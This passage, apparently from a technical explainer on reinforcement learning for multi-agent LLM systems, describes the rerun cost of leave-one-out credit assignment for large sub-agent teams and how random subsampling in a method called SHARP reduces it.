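Some commercial systems are far larger. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, the developer of Kimi K2.6 reports teams of up to 300 sub-agents taking 4,000 coordinated steps. Removing each sub-agent once from a team that size would require 300 partial reruns for every run of the team. SHARP can reduce the number of reruns by computing credits for only a fraction of the workers and giving the others 0. If it picks the workers at random, this shrinks the average credit without favouring any worker, but each worker learns from its own removal less often.
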